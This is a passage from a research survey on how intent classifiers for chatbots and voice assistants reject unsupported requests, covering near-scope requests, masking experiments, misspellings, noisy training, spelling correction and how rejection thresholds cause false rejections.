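Zhang and colleagues trained five encoders of about BERT's size: BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, ELECTRA and ToD-BERT, a version of BERT trained further on conversations between users and assistants. They trained each on 5 or 10 examples per supported intent and no unsupported requests. The score was the maximum softmax probability. They chose the threshold on separate development data to maximise the percentage of supported requests handled correctly plus the percentage of unsupported requests caught. A supported request counted as correct only if the classifier accepted it and chose the right intent.

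They tuned the threshold separately for near-scope requests and for unrelated ones, which were CLINC150's original unsupported queries. The development data for the near-scope test contained other queries from the same held-out intents. Designers of a real assistant would not have such examples, since they do not know in advance which unsupported services customers will ask about.

### Near-scope requests are harder to reject

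RoBERTa did best overall. With five examples per intent in the banking domain, it correctly rejected 97.0% of unrelated requests but only 78.4% of near-scope ones.

| Supported intents | Examples per intent | Near-scope test: supported handled correctly | Near-scope test: unsupported caught | Unrelated test: supported handled correctly | Unrelated test: unsupported caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
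| CLINC150 banking | 5 | 83.8% | 78.4% | 83.8% | 97.0% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 5 | 64.5% | 86.8% | 81.2% | 96.7% |
| BANKING77 | 5 | 43.0% | 83.1% | 62.1% | 93.9% |
| CLINC150 banking | 10 | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.2% | 95.6% |
| CLINC150 credit cards | 10 | 81.0% | 83.9% | 87.5% | 94.6% |
| BANKING77 | 10 | 59.7% | 79.1% | 70.3% | 94.0% |

The first row is the easiest to interpret. The two tests had separately tuned thresholds, but RoBERTa handled the same share of supported requests correctly in both, so the results differ only in the unsupported requests it caught.

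In the credit card domain, RoBERTa seems to do better on near-scope requests, catching 86.8%, but it also rejected about 35% of supported requests. The test set had 500 supported and 350 near-scope requests, and 63.3% of the requests RoBERTa rejected were unsupported, so about 176 of the rejected requests were supported. The same calculation for the unrelated test gives about 91, or 18%. On BANKING77 with five examples, RoBERTa rejected roughly half of all supported requests in the near-scope test and a fifth in the unrelated one. Near-scope requests therefore cause false rejections indirectly, because a threshold high enough to reject them also rejects many requests the system could have handled.

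Doubling the number of examples did not reliably help. In the banking domain, RoBERTa caught 8 percentage points more near-scope requests with ten examples than with five, but handled 7 points fewer supported ones correctly. The sum of the two percentages barely changed there, from 162.2 to 163.0, but rose from 126.1 to 138.8 on BANKING77. A system that rejected everything would score 100. The share of near-scope requests caught also varied between training runs, by around 6 points in the banking domain with five examples, compared with about 1 point for unrelated requests. Small differences between encoders on the near-scope test are therefore not reliable.

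The other encoders had the same difficulty. With five examples per intent in the banking domain, ELECTRA caught 89.4% of near-scope requests, more than RoBERTa, but it handled only 64.8% of supported requests correctly. ToD-BERT's extra training on dialogues gave it no advantage over BERT on this test. The confidence scores of near-scope requests overlapped with those of supported requests and were higher than those of unrelated ones. RoBERTa's confidence on near-scope requests, which should be low, went up when it trained on all 50 available examples per intent instead of five.

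Zhang and colleagues tuned the threshold for each test, so results with a fixed acceptance rate for supported requests are a useful comparison. Cho and colleagues trained BERT on a quarter of CLINC150's intents and treated the rest as unsupported. With cosine similarity and a threshold that accepted 95% of supported requests, BERT accepted between 25.7% and 27.6% of the unsupported ones, depending on which layers supplied the vector. The corresponding figure for CLINC150's original unsupported queries was 12.1%. Fewer known intents may explain part of the difference, but the held-out intents also come from the same ten domains as the supported ones, and many presumably closely resemble a supported one.

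The gap also appeared in larger models the following year. *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) tested Meta's LLaMA models, with 7 to 65 billion parameters, on half of CLINC150's banking intents and held out the other half. Without any training on the task, the smallest model accepted 58.7% of the held-out requests at the same 95% setting, and the largest accepted 20.0%. In a separate test, with sentences from film reviews as the supported class and other kinds of text as the unsupported one, both accepted less than 1% of the unsupported text. Film reviews differ from those texts much more than banking requests differ from small talk, so this comparison exaggerates the gap. Using a larger model and training on the supported intents both helped with near-scope requests.

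### Masking the shared words

To see which intents RoBERTa confused, Zhang and colleagues took the version trained on all 50 examples per intent and counted how often it predicted each supported intent for queries from each held-out intent. When it misclassified queries from a held-out intent, it tended to assign them to one or two particular supported intents.

Shared keywords seemed the likely cause of the confusion, so the researchers took the three most confused pairs of intents in the banking domain and counted the words shared by both intents in each pair, leaving out function words such as "the". In the development queries, they then replaced the five most frequent shared words with RoBERTa's mask symbol and had the same classifier label the queries again. The mask symbol is a placeholder from RoBERTa's original training, in which the model learned to predict hidden words from the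 rest of the sentence.

The word that the held-out intent "bill due" and the supported intent "bill balance" shared most often was "bill", with a count of 60. The next four were "pay", "need", "know" and "due", with counts of 7 to 9. After masking, which replaced each masked word with X, one query read "i X to X what day i X to X my water X". RoBERTa still assigned it to "bill balance" with a confidence of 0.84. Most of the confused pairs stayed confused after masking, a result Zhang and colleagues call surprising.

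Their second printed example comes from the credit card domain, where "improve credit score" was held out and "credit score" was supported. The words "credit" and "score" had counts of 99 and 76. After masking, a query read "i'd X to make my X X better", and RoBERTa assigned it to "credit limit change" rather than "credit score", with a confidence of 0.86. The masked words may well have determined which intent RoBERTa chose, but its confidence stayed high without them.

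These two confidence values are hard to interpret because Zhang and colleagues don't give the values before masking. A fall from 0.99 to 0.84 would mean something different from a rise from 0.70 to 0.84. The classifier also had only ten intents to choose from, which makes high confidence easier to reach. If the other nine intents have equal logits, the top intent's logit must be 3.9 higher than theirs to give a probability of 0.84. With 150 intents, as in the earlier example with "text", it would have to be 6.7 higher. Only two of the ten supported banking intents, "bill balance" and "pay bill", are about bills, so the classifier has few plausible intents for a query that looks like a question about a bill.

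### Why the confusion might survive

The main cause of these errors may be that RoBERTa recognises the general subject of a sentence, household bills in this case, from all of its words rather than from a few shared keywords. It would then not learn to separate due dates from amounts, because it never saw a request about due dates in training. A classifier learns the distinctions that its labels require, and it can tell "bill balance" apart from "change PIN" without that one. If this explanation is right, near-scope errors would occur even in a classifier that gave every word its proper weight.

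The cue may also have survived the masking. The masked query about the bill still contains "my water", and few words other than "bill" are likely to follow. RoBERTa was originally trained to guess masked words, so its vector for the masked position may already reflect the missing word. "Water" may itself be a cue if people asking for the balance of a bill often mentioned their water bill. The method of choosing words to mask was also crude. Choosing words by their frequency in both intents picks out "need" and "know", which are hardly keywords, and may miss rarer words that the classifier relies on. Zhang and colleagues considered masking the top ten or fifteen words but decided against it because masking five already removed much of each query.

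The classifier's output on masked sentences may also be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary ones. RoBERTa was originally trained on masked text, but the intent classifier built on it was trained only on complete sentences. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, raise a general objection to this kind of test. They imagine a BERT classifier trained to label single words as positive or negative. Masking the word leaves only the mask symbol. The classifier learned nothing about that symbol from its training data, so its output depends largely on its starting weights and other chance factors in training.

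Hase and colleagues also measured the effect by removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random from sentences in two standard datasets, then comparing ordinary classifiers with classifiers trained on both damaged and complete sentences. Training on damaged sentences raised accuracy on such sentences by up to 22.9 percentage points, and lowered accuracy on complete sentences by only 0.7 points on average across six datasets. Both kinds of classifier received the same words, so much of the ordinary classifiers' loss came from the input being unfamiliar. The distortion in the RoBERTa experiment could be much smaller, however, because 22.9 points is the largest gain they found and the mask symbol was among the least disruptive of the five ways to remove words.

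Models for other tasks are also known to make confident predictions on damaged sentences. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018) removed words from inputs for as long as the model's prediction stayed the same. The inputs often shrank to one or two words, and the models were about as confident as before, although people could no longer work out the answer. A confidence of 0.84 on the masked water bill query is therefore weak evidence that the remaining words justify the prediction. Masking does not always mislead, though. For hate speech detection, *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (2022) compared masking words with replacing them with plausible ones from a language model. The individual values differed, but the overall trends were the same.

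The finding about intent pairs is thus more reliable than the two confidence values. It counts against the simplest keyword explanation, in which RoBERTa accepts a near-scope request only because it shares a word such as "bill" with supported requests. It does not rule out reliance on other words, or on a masked word that the encoder can predict. For near-scope requests, the missing distinction in the training data seems at least as plausible a cause of the errors as the keywords.

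### Changing words in natural sentences

A better experiment would use complete, natural sentences and vary the keyword and the subject separately. For the intent "bill balance", four invented requests show the design:

| | Contains "bill" | Does not contain "bill" |
|---|---|---|
| About paying for water | what day is my water bill due | what day do i have to pay the water company |
| About something else | which senator wrote the water bill | which senator wrote the water law |

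All four requests are unsupported. If the classifier relies on the keyword, the two requests in the left column should get high scores, including the one about the senator. If it responds to the subject, the top row should score high with or without "bill". Scoring many such sets with one classifier at one threshold would show how much each factor contributes. Replacing "water" as well would test whether the classifier was relying on that word instead of the keyword.

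Researchers could test whether the masks themselves distorted the result by repeating the experiment with a classifier trained on masked sentences, as Hase and colleagues recommend. They could also mask five random words instead of the five shared ones. If this changed the predictions just as much, the shared words would have no special role.

Existing studies cover parts of this design. *UNMASK* edits a suspected cue out of natural sentences, but for inference and sentiment, not intents. Zhang, Singh and colleagues used negated requests to study intents, but set no rejection threshold in that experiment. Their work also showed how easily such edits go wrong. When GPT-4 was told only to negate a question about restrictions on carry-on bags, it rewrote it as a question about whether there were *no* restrictions, which is still the same intent. The researchers had to write negated intents by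 hand first, then have the model edit each request to fit one.

Fang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *ChatGPT as Data Augmentation for Compositional Generalization*, instead reduced the overlap in wording between training and test queries. They removed queries until few training and test pairs shared long sequences of words. On the remaining BANKING77 data, with three quarters of the intents known, a BERT-based detector reached an F1 score of 64.3 on supported intents and 53.4 on unsupported requests. Fang and colleagues call such results poor and interpret them as a failure to handle new combinations of words. But removing queries also shrank the training set, so the low scores may not be due to wording alone.

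### Topical overlap in deployed assistants

Unsupported requests that resemble supported ones are a practical problem for companies that sell assistants. *Distinguish Sense from Nonsense* (Qian, Qi and colleagues, 2023) describes IBM's platform, which more than 10,000 customers used to build chatbots. Chatbot designers expect their chatbots to recognise unsupported topics even when those topics overlap heavily with supported ones. Most designers are not machine learning experts, and they often supply few examples per intent and no examples of unsupported requests.

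In an example from the paper, one keyword can lead to two kinds of false acceptance. A designer trains a shop's assistant on "Can I buy a cell phone?" and lists "galaxy" as another word for a phone. Because of that keyword, the assistant may wrongly accept a sentence about galaxies of stars and dust, which has nothing to do with the shop, or a question about the latest Galaxy model, which is on the right subject but has no matching intent.

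Supported intents also overlap, which can cause false rejections. Qian and colleagues give the request "I need to talk to a agent about my retirement account". The right intent is "agent", but "retirement account" fits almost as well, so the two may split the probability between them. If both have a logit of 5 and eight other intents have 0, each of the two gets a probability of 0.49. A threshold of 0.70 would reject the request even though it strongly matches two supported intents. The energy score would still be high, at 5.7, so the choice of score matters here, unlike in the earlier examples.

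IBM's system uses a second component to lower the intent classifier's confidence $c$. It finds the stored example closest to the request and computes

$$c_{\text{final}} = (1 - f(d)) \cdot c$$

where $d$ is the cosine distance to that example. The function $f$ equals $d$ at distances of 0.5 and above, and falls off along an S-shaped curve below that, at a rate set by a constant $a$. The system rejects requests with a final confidence below 0.2 by default. Take a request with a confidence of 0.9. At a distance of 0.8, its final confidence is 0.18, and the system rejects it. At a distance of 0.2, with $a$ set to 10, it keeps a confidence of 0.86. Near-scope requests usually lie close to supported examples, so the distance alone does little to stop them. The system can discount them more heavily if the nearest stored example is one that the designer labelled as unsupported, because it then adds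 a constant to the distance.

Qian and colleagues tested this method on eight public datasets, with near-scope examples in the training data. They compared it with the extra-class method.

| Method | Near-scope requests caught | Unrelated requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | 92.8% | 32.7% |
| Discounted confidence | 80.8% | 71.4% |

Near-scope requests were now easier to catch than unrelated ones, the reverse of what Zhang and colleagues had found. This is probably because the near-scope test requests belonged to the same held-out intents as the near-scope training examples. Once a classifier is trained on labelled requests for due dates, it can learn "bill due" like any other intent, which removes most of the difficulty. This fits the explanation that the original training data lacked the necessary distinction. Training on labelled examples does not help with near-scope requests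 that nobody thought to label. Qian and colleagues describe their method as on par with the extra class on near-scope requests, but it trails by 12 points. Its advantage on unrelated requests is much larger.

*Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing* (2025) describes a way to get such examples without collecting unsupported requests. Its system passes uncertain requests to a language model, which picks an intent from a short list or answers "out of scope". The training data includes a second copy of each supported request, with the correct intent left off the list and "out of scope" as the right answer. How closely this copy resembles a near-scope request depends on which intents are on the list. A question about a due date is a hard case if the list includes "bill balance", but an easy one if the list has only PIN changes and fraud reports.

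Results were much worse on HINT3, three small datasets that Qian and colleagues include to represent the uneven data of real customers. The discounting method caught only 54.9% of unsupported requests there, compared with 79.3% across all the datasets. Topical overlap can't be the main reason, because the HINT3 test sets contain 1,413 unrelated requests and only 166 near-scope ones.

Before releasing the method to users, IBM ran it for months on a random 10% of live traffic. For more than 85% of requests, the top confidence differed by less than 10% from the previous system's. This stability matters to customers whose chatbots hand a conversation to a human agent, or ask a follow-up question, at a particular confidence level. However, Qian and colleagues do not report how many of the live requests were near-scope or how many of those the assistants wrongly accepted.

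## Misspellings, abbreviations and slang

The way people wrote to the companies in the HINT3 datasets might explain IBM's poor results there, which topical overlap could not. According to *HINT3* (2020), the test queries are the first messages that three live chat systems received from users over 15 days. They contain slang, acronyms, misspellings, grammatical mistakes and sentences that mix two languages. Pairs of annotators agreed on the right intent only 73% to 80% of the time. The annotators also labelled every mixed-language query as out of scope, so if a system correctly identifies the intent of such a query, its answer counts as a false acceptance.

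*A Catalog of Data Errors* (2026) distinguishes misspellings, where the writer doesn't know or misremembers the spelling, from typos, which are slips in typing. Typos usually substitute, insert, delete, repeat or transpose letters. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, note that the field has no agreed definition and uses "misspelling", "typo" and "noise" more or less interchangeably. A classifier receives only the letters, so the reason for an error doesn't affect its output.

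### How a wrong letter lowers the score

BERT's tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 pieces. For each word, it finds the longest piece that matches the beginning, cuts that piece off and repeats the search on the rest. Common words are in the vocabulary, so they stay whole, but misspelling or capitalizing them can split them into several pieces. *On the Robustness of Intent Classification and Slot Labeling* (Sengupta, Krone and Mansour, 2021) gives the examples of a misspelled "what", which becomes "wa" and "t", and "would" in capitals, which becomes "W", "O", "U" and "LD".

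A longer word can break into more pieces when misspelled. In an invented vocabulary containing "recommendations", "rec", "com", "end" and "ations", the correct spelling is one piece, but "reccomendations" splits into the other four pieces. Each of these also occurs in many unrelated words.

The tokenizer also splits rare words that are spelled correctly, so fragments are not a problem in themselves. During pretraining on large amounts of text, the encoder learns what the usual sequences of fragments mean. The sequence for a particular misspelling appears in that text much less often, if at all, so the encoder has to rely more on the neighbouring words.

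A misspelled word can have a very different vector from the correct spelling. In an experiment described by Sperduti and Moreo, Benamar and colleagues (2022) took 100 misspelled words from each of three kinds of French text and used two French versions of BERT to compare their vectors with those of the correct spellings. The average cosine similarity was 39% for medical text, 27% for emails and 19% for legal text. When the researchers added each word's part of speech, one model reached 92% on the emails. These figures are for individual words, however, and a request also contains other words that may be spelled correctly.

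The number of fragments matters if the system averages the token vectors, as Cho and colleagues' system does within each layer. "Give me restaurant recommendations" has four tokens, so the keyword makes up a quarter of the average. The misspelling above raises the count to seven, and its four fragments make up four sevenths of the average. The error therefore removes the keyword and gives the fragments that replace it more weight than the keyword had.

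Suppose, as an invented example, that a request's vector has one axis for the keyword, one for the other words and one for unrelated meanings. The correctly spelled request lies at (3, 3, 0), in the same direction as a training example, so its cosine score is 1. If each of the four fragments adds 1 to the unrelated axis and nothing to the keyword axis, the misspelled request lies at (0, 3, 4) and scores 0.42. If the encoder recovers part of the keyword's meaning from context, so that each fragment also adds 0.5 to the keyword axis, the request lies at (2, 3, 4) and scores 0.66. In both cases, the right intent may still be the nearest even though the score has fallen below the threshold.

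### Ten rejected requests

Cho and colleagues list ten supported requests from CLINC150 that their system rejected and that contain misspellings or nonstandard or uncommon words.

| Request | Correct intent | Nearest intent |
|---|---|---|
| I apprecaite the help from you | thank you | thank you |
| How much is alorie intake | calories | calories |
| Give me restaurant reccomendations | restaurant suggestion | restaurant suggestion |
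| I appeciate it | thank you | yes |
| tell me how to spent frightened | spelling | spending history |
| What's your bday | the assistant's age | the assistant's hobbies |
| This charge is bs | report fraud | international fees |
| 10-4 | yes | calculator |
| Ya | yes | goodbye |
| Is it ok to use oil spray instead of canola oil | ingredient substitution | how to change a car's oil |

Cho and colleagues write that the system predicts the true intent of misspelled requests despite their low scores. This is true of only three of the five misspelled requests in the table. For the table's other five requests, the nearest intent is always wrong.

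Four of the misspellings damage a keyword, and whether the intent is still recognizable seems to depend on the remaining words. "I apprecaite the help from you" still contains "help from you", which suggests thanks. "I appeciate it" leaves only "I" and "it", and the system classified it as a "yes". In "How much is alorie intake", "intake" probably preserves the link to calories. The system's training hides random runs of characters, which exposed it to some damaged words, but evidently not enough for these cases.

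The request to spell "frightened" is different because the mistake produces "spent", a correctly spelled English word that the tokenizer is unlikely to split. The mistake replaces a keyword for the right intent with a word close to a keyword for another, so the nearest intent is spending history.

Users presumably typed "bday", "bs" and "10-4" on purpose, so these are not misspellings. Cho and colleagues believe that the encoder has no meaning for such tokens. BERT was originally trained on books and Wikipedia, where people probably rarely use "bs" to complain about a charge. "10-4" is radio slang for "understood", but it also looks like a subtraction, which would explain the calculator prediction. "Ya" is a one-word request, so there are no other words to make up for the encoder's missing meaning.

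The question about oil spray contains only ordinary words, but its phrasing is probably rare among the training examples for ingredient substitution. It also contains "oil", a keyword for changing a car's oil. The same word led the system to wrongly accept "What oil is best for chicken". Here it pointed a supported request towards the wrong intent, and the system then rejected the request.

The remedy depends on the cause. Spelling correction can fix a misspelled keyword, but "bday" needs an encoder or a dictionary that covers the abbreviation, and the question about oil spray needs more varied training examples.

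### Losses in intent accuracy

Sengupta and colleagues at Amazon measured the effect of seven kinds of noise they had found to be common in requests to deployed assistants. They used two older datasets, ATIS (893 test requests about flights) and Snips (700 test requests, such as commands to play music). For most kinds of noise, trained staff rewrote up to about 240 requests from each dataset. For misspellings, a program replaced 15% of the words with real people's misspellings from a public collection.

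The researchers trained a BERT classifier on the original data, then again on data that also contained a mix of all the kinds of noise. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the classifier chose the right intent.

| Noise in the test requests | ATIS, ordinary training | ATIS, noisy training | Snips, ordinary training | Snips, noisy training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.9% | 97.5% | 98.3% | 98.8% |
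| Misspellings | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.9% |
| Abbreviations | 85.5% | 89.2% | 97.6% | 98.6% |
| All capitals | 72.2% | 98.3% | 23.3% | 98.6% |
| Synonyms | 76.8% | 91.7% | 98.5% | 98.8% |
| Paraphrases | 77.8% | 91.4% | 98.5% | 99.2% |
| Other forms of a word | 97.4% | 97.1% | 98.0% | 98.7% |
| Added punctuation | 98.9% | 99.2% | not tested | not tested |

Sengupta and colleagues report that misspellings lowered performance by at most 0.2 percentage points, although another test in the same paper shows a fall from 98.8% to 97.3% on ATIS. Both losses are small compared with the 19.8-point drop that synonyms caused on ATIS.

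The loss from synonyms is an example of keyword reliance. In the ATIS training data, "flight" goes with the intent for flights and "plane" with the intent for types of aircraft. Replacing "flight" with "plane" in a request where the two meant the same thing changed the classifier's prediction from flights to aircraft. Both words are spelled correctly and common in BERT's pretraining text. Synonyms did no harm on Snips, which has a more varied vocabulary.

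Abbreviations also did much more damage on ATIS than on Snips. Sengupta and colleagues suggest this is because the ATIS abbreviations were often specific to travel, such as "tix" for "tickets", while those in Snips were more general, such as "@" for "at". BERT had probably seen the general ones more often. Capital letters were the most harmful because they broke nearly every word into fragments, whereas a misspelling damages only one word.

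These figures measure intent accuracy, not rejection. By that measure, Cho and colleagues' system was correct on "Give me restaurant reccomendations" because it identified the intent, even though it rejected the request. The number of false rejections could double or stay the same while intent accuracy remained at 97%. The experiment can't distinguish between these cases because it had no rejection threshold and no unsupported requests.

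The same BERT model also had to find details such as cities and times in each request, and misspellings lowered its F1 score on this task by 8.6 points on ATIS and 5.1 points on Snips. One source of errors was "nite" instead of "night". These drops are a sign that misspellings affected the model more than the accuracy figures suggest. Its representation of single words was clearly worse, even where the intent was still right. ATIS and Snips also have few intents (20 and 7 in the test data), so a misspelled request can be confused with fewer other intents than in CLINC150.

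### Real and artificial misspellings

The source of the misspellings affects the results. Sperduti and Moreo distinguish natural misspellings, which occur in real text, from synthetic ones, which a program generates. They use the term "hybrid" for real errors inserted into other sentences. The misspellings in ATIS and Snips are hybrid.

Synthetic errors tend to be somewhat more harmful than natural ones. Ravichander and colleagues (2021), whose work Sperduti and Moreo summarise, produced natural typos by asking people to retype questions without correcting their mistakes. Question-answering models, including BERT and RoBERTa, got worse with all types of noise, but on average slightly more so with synthetic errors. Agarwal and colleagues (2007) also found that older classifiers handled real noise better than synthetic noise. They suggested that users repeat the same abbreviations and errors,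 which gives a classifier a pattern to learn.

Redundancy in the text may matter even more. Classifiers could still sort news stories and newsgroup posts by topic fairly well after Agarwal and colleagues corrupted up to 40% of the words. A short request may contain only one keyword, and a misspelling could hide it from the classifier.

### Typos with a fixed threshold

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) comes closest to testing rejection. It evaluates two models, Laya and Jev 1.13, on requests from MASSIVE, a multilingual dataset of voice assistant commands. Both models receive a request with a list of possible intents and return a probability for each intent. Laya has open weights, and its multilingual version has 322 million parameters, about three times as many as BERT-base. Jev 1.13 is available only through a paid interface, and its maker has not published its size or design.

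Using only clean requests, Brom set a threshold on the top probability so that at least 95% of accepted decisions should be correct. It then applied the same threshold to requests with typos in 10% of the words, some words swapped, and punctuation and accents removed. Brom repeated this with many samples of clean requests. In English, the accuracy of a version of Laya trained further on the dataset fell from 97.3% on clean text to 93.9% on noisy text. Its accepted decisions met the 95% target on clean text with every sample, but missed it on noisy text with 97% of the samples. Jev's accuracy fell only from 96.1% to 94.8%, but it still missed the target on noisy text with 75% of the samples.

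In these failures, the system accepts a supported request but assigns it the wrong intent. These errors get through partly because the threshold rejects so few requests. With a 95% target, Jev accepted more than 99% of clean English requests, so the accuracy of its accepted decisions was nearly the same as its overall accuracy. Once noise lowered the overall accuracy to 94.8%, the target was very hard to meet. A stricter threshold would catch more of these errors but would also reject more requests that the model had classified correctly.

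In a harsher test, Brom searched for the single typo that most reduced the model's probability for its original answer. One typo changed the further-trained Laya's answer to 27.5% of 200 Portuguese requests, and three typos changed its answer to 77.5%. The answers that changed had a median probability of 0.9999 on the clean requests, so high confidence did not prevent a change. Ordinary users do not choose the worst possible typo, so these percentages do not estimate error rates in practice.

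The published examples show that a typo can either lower the top intent's probability below the rejection threshold or produce a wrong intent with a probability above it. Laya assigned "open temperature" to a weather intent with a probability of 0.9993. With the typo "open temprature", its top intent was playing music, with a probability of 0.33, so a system with a threshold of 0.70 would have rejected the request. The Portuguese request "eliminar uma lista" (delete a list) became "eiminar uma lisha" after two typos, and Laya assigned it to the intent for brightening the lights with a probability of 0.90. The same system would have accepted that prediction and brightened the lights.

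Brom's noise experiment does not report how many supported requests fell below the threshold, and it included no unsupported requests. A search of work through 2026 found no direct measurement of how many more supported requests a system rejects because of typos, though one may exist. *RADDLE* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for dialogue systems, shows how this gap in the evidence can arise. It includes requests with typos, such as "Plz tell me addr", and requests outside the system's domain, but it tests them separately, so the results would not show whether a system mistakes the first kind for the second.

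The average false rejection rate can also hide the problem. Suppose a system rejects 5% of supported requests with a correctly spelled keyword and 40% of those with a misspelled one. If a tenth of requests have a misspelled keyword, the overall rate is 8.5%, which is only modestly higher than 5%, even though users who spell badly would have their requests rejected much more often than everyone else.

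### Rejections by a voice assistant

Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, examined utterances rejected by a deployed smartwatch assistant that gives health support to German-speaking users, most of them between 60 and 90 years old. The assistant transcribes speech, chooses an intent and gives a fallback reply if its confidence is below a threshold. About 6% to 7% of all requests received the fallback reply. After removing duplicates, replies in the middle of a dialogue and empty transcripts, the researchers were left with 3,030 rejected utterances from six months of use.

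Most of these (70.6%) were background speech, a television or an accidental activation, not requests to the assistant. Another 731 (24.1%) were clear requests for something the assistant could do, and 103 (3.4%) were clear requests for something it could not. About 88% of the clear requests were therefore false rejections.

The dataset contains none of the supported requests that the assistant accepted, so 88% is not the share of supported requests it rejected. The figure also doesn't measure the harm from misspellings, because Schneider and colleagues did not count how many of the 731 requests contained a wrong word. Most of these requests were open-ended, such as general knowledge questions and requests for news, while requests involving timers and health measurements were less common. This suggests that varied phrasing was a major cause of the rejections, perhaps more so than transcription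 errors.

Speech recognition produces its own kind of error, replacing what was said with other real words. In one of Schneider and colleagues' examples, the recogniser confuses "Tassen" (cups) with "Tasten" (buttons). In *RADDLE*, "what's available" becomes "once available", and "postcode" becomes "postcard". The tokenizer handles these words normally, but, as with "spent" for "spell", the classifier receives a familiar word that may be evidence for another intent. Ravichander and colleagues found that speech recognition was the most harmful kind of natural noise in their study.

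### Training on noisy text

Developers can also train a classifier on misspelled requests. The simplest method is to add copies of the training requests with artificial errors and the same labels. In Sengupta and colleagues' experiment, adding a mixture of all kinds of noise restored most of the accuracy lost to capitals, synonyms and paraphrases, but lowered accuracy on clean ATIS requests by 0.4 points. It helped much less with abbreviations on ATIS, where accuracy rose from 85.5% to 89.2%. The program that generated abbreviations for training produced only 40% of those the staff used in the ATIS test, compared with 74% for Snips.

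Training on one kind of noise sometimes helped with another. Training on synonyms alone raised accuracy on ATIS paraphrases from 77.8% to 91.0%, probably because it weakened the link between single words and intents. Training on no other kind of noise helped much with capitals on both datasets. Sperduti and Moreo similarly report that in other language tasks, models trained on some artificial misspellings still did badly on different ones. They add that any set of artificial errors overrepresents some types and can't cover every way to misspell a word, especially as people's habits change.

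Another method changes how the tokenizer splits words during training. Sengupta and colleagues randomly split known words, so that "fly" stayed whole about two thirds of the time and otherwise became "f" and "ly" or three single letters. This trained the classifier on fragments of known words as well as the whole words. It raised the F1 score for finding details in misspelled ATIS requests from 86.5 to 92.7, but it reduced intent accuracy on clean ATIS requests from 97.9% to 95.7% and made most results on Snips slightly worse.

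Brom obtained a smaller gain with Laya by adding noise to half of the training requests. Accuracy on noisy requests rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese and 0.8 points in English, with no measurable loss on clean ones. The Portuguese gain was about half of the accuracy lost to noise.

None of these experiments measured how noisy training affects unsupported requests. It should raise the scores of misspelled supported requests, which would reduce false rejections, but it could also create new keywords. On a keyboard, "s" is next to "x", so a program that imitates typos may turn "send a text to my sister" into "send a test to my sister" and keep the label "text". After enough such examples, "when is my driving test" could get a higher score for that label. To test for this, researchers would have to compare false acceptances before and after noisy training, at a threshold that accepts the same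 share of clean supported requests.

### Correcting the text first

The alternative is to repair the request before it reaches the classifier. Sperduti and Moreo describe this as common in industry because the rest of the system can then work with clean text. Qian and colleagues list spellchecking among the steps that IBM's platform performs on each request, with a limit of 10 milliseconds for all the steps together. They also consider it necessary to normalise slang, emojis and deliberately repeated letters before deciding whether to reject a request.

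A simple corrector looks up each word in a dictionary and replaces an unknown word with the closest known one. It measures closeness by edit distance, the number of letters it must insert, delete or substitute. "Alorie" is one edit from "calorie" and "reccomendations" is two from "recommendations", so a corrector with a limit of two edits could repair both. This limit still misses some real errors. *Multipurpose Intelligent Process Automation via Conversational Assistant* (2020) describes a German mathematics assistant that used the same limit and failed to correct "Differnezialrechnung" to "Differentialrechnung" (differential calculus).

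The method works poorly for slang. "Bday" is four edits from "birthday" but only one from "day", so the corrector might produce "What's your day". It would also leave "spent" alone because the word is in the dictionary. A corrector that uses the surrounding words could do better in both cases, though "tell me how to spent frightened" has few words that would help it. Some words also have more than one correct spelling. Sperduti and Moreo give the example of "labor" and "labour", which a system should treat alike.

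A spelling corrector can also introduce errors by changing unfamiliar words that are correct. Designers on IBM's platform can define special terms that occur in no other text, and Qian and colleagues require the rejection step to distinguish these from gibberish. If a product's name is missing from the corrector's dictionary, the corrector may replace it with an ordinary word, removing the classifier's evidence that the request was supported. Adding such names to the dictionary can prevent this, but the corrector may then change other words into product names.

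Spelling correction could cause a false acceptance in the same way. Suppose a user asks an assistant "who was tex ritter", a question about a country singer that matches none of its intents. If "tex" is not in the dictionary, the corrector could change it to "text", a keyword for sending messages. The risk should be greatest when the dictionary comes from the assistant's own training data, because most of the possible corrections are then words from supported requests. This too is inferred from how correctors work, and no source here measured how often it happens.

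IBM's platform has a related step that replaces words chosen by a designer. If the designer declares that "iphone 11" and "iphone xr" both stand for "cell phone", the system gives requests that differ only in those names the same intent and confidence. This prevents false rejections of unfamiliar model names, but it can also cause false acceptances, as in the earlier "galaxy" example.

The closest thing to a measurement comes from speech recognition. A recogniser produces several possible transcripts of an utterance, and *Towards Better Understanding of Spontaneous Conversations* (2019) tests a method that favours transcripts matching a known intent. The system had 313 intents, with an average of 169 example phrases each. The method recognised 25.1% more intents, but some of its changes created an intent the speaker had not expressed. In a check of 500 changes from conversations about cancellations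 and refunds, matches of at least three words were more likely to be right than wrong. The paper recommends against changes based on only one or two words, which rules out most corrections that depend on a single keyword.

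## How the threshold turns a right prediction into a rejection

Cho and colleagues list 15 supported requests that their system wrongly rejected. The system had ranked the right intent first for six of them, three with a misspelling and three without a keyword. The researchers chose the examples, so this count doesn't show how often such rejections happen. In the other nine cases, the rejection prevented a wrong answer. Without it, a user who typed "Ya" to agree would have got a goodbye, and one who called a charge "bs" would have got an explanation of international fees.

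The system's accuracy gives a rough minimum for the share of rejected supported requests that had the right predicted intent. Before any rejection, the system chose the right intent for 96.96% of CLINC150's 4,500 supported test requests, so it was wrong on about 137. A threshold that accepts 95% of supported requests rejects 225. Even if those included all 137 wrong predictions, the other 88, or 39% of the rejections, would have had the right intent. The share would be higher if any wrong predictions scored above the threshold.

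For an ordinary BERT classifier with 95.6% accuracy, the same calculation puts the minimum share of right predictions among in-scope rejections at only 12%. As classifiers improve, they make fewer wrong predictions, so a threshold that still accepts 95% of in-scope queries must reject more right ones.

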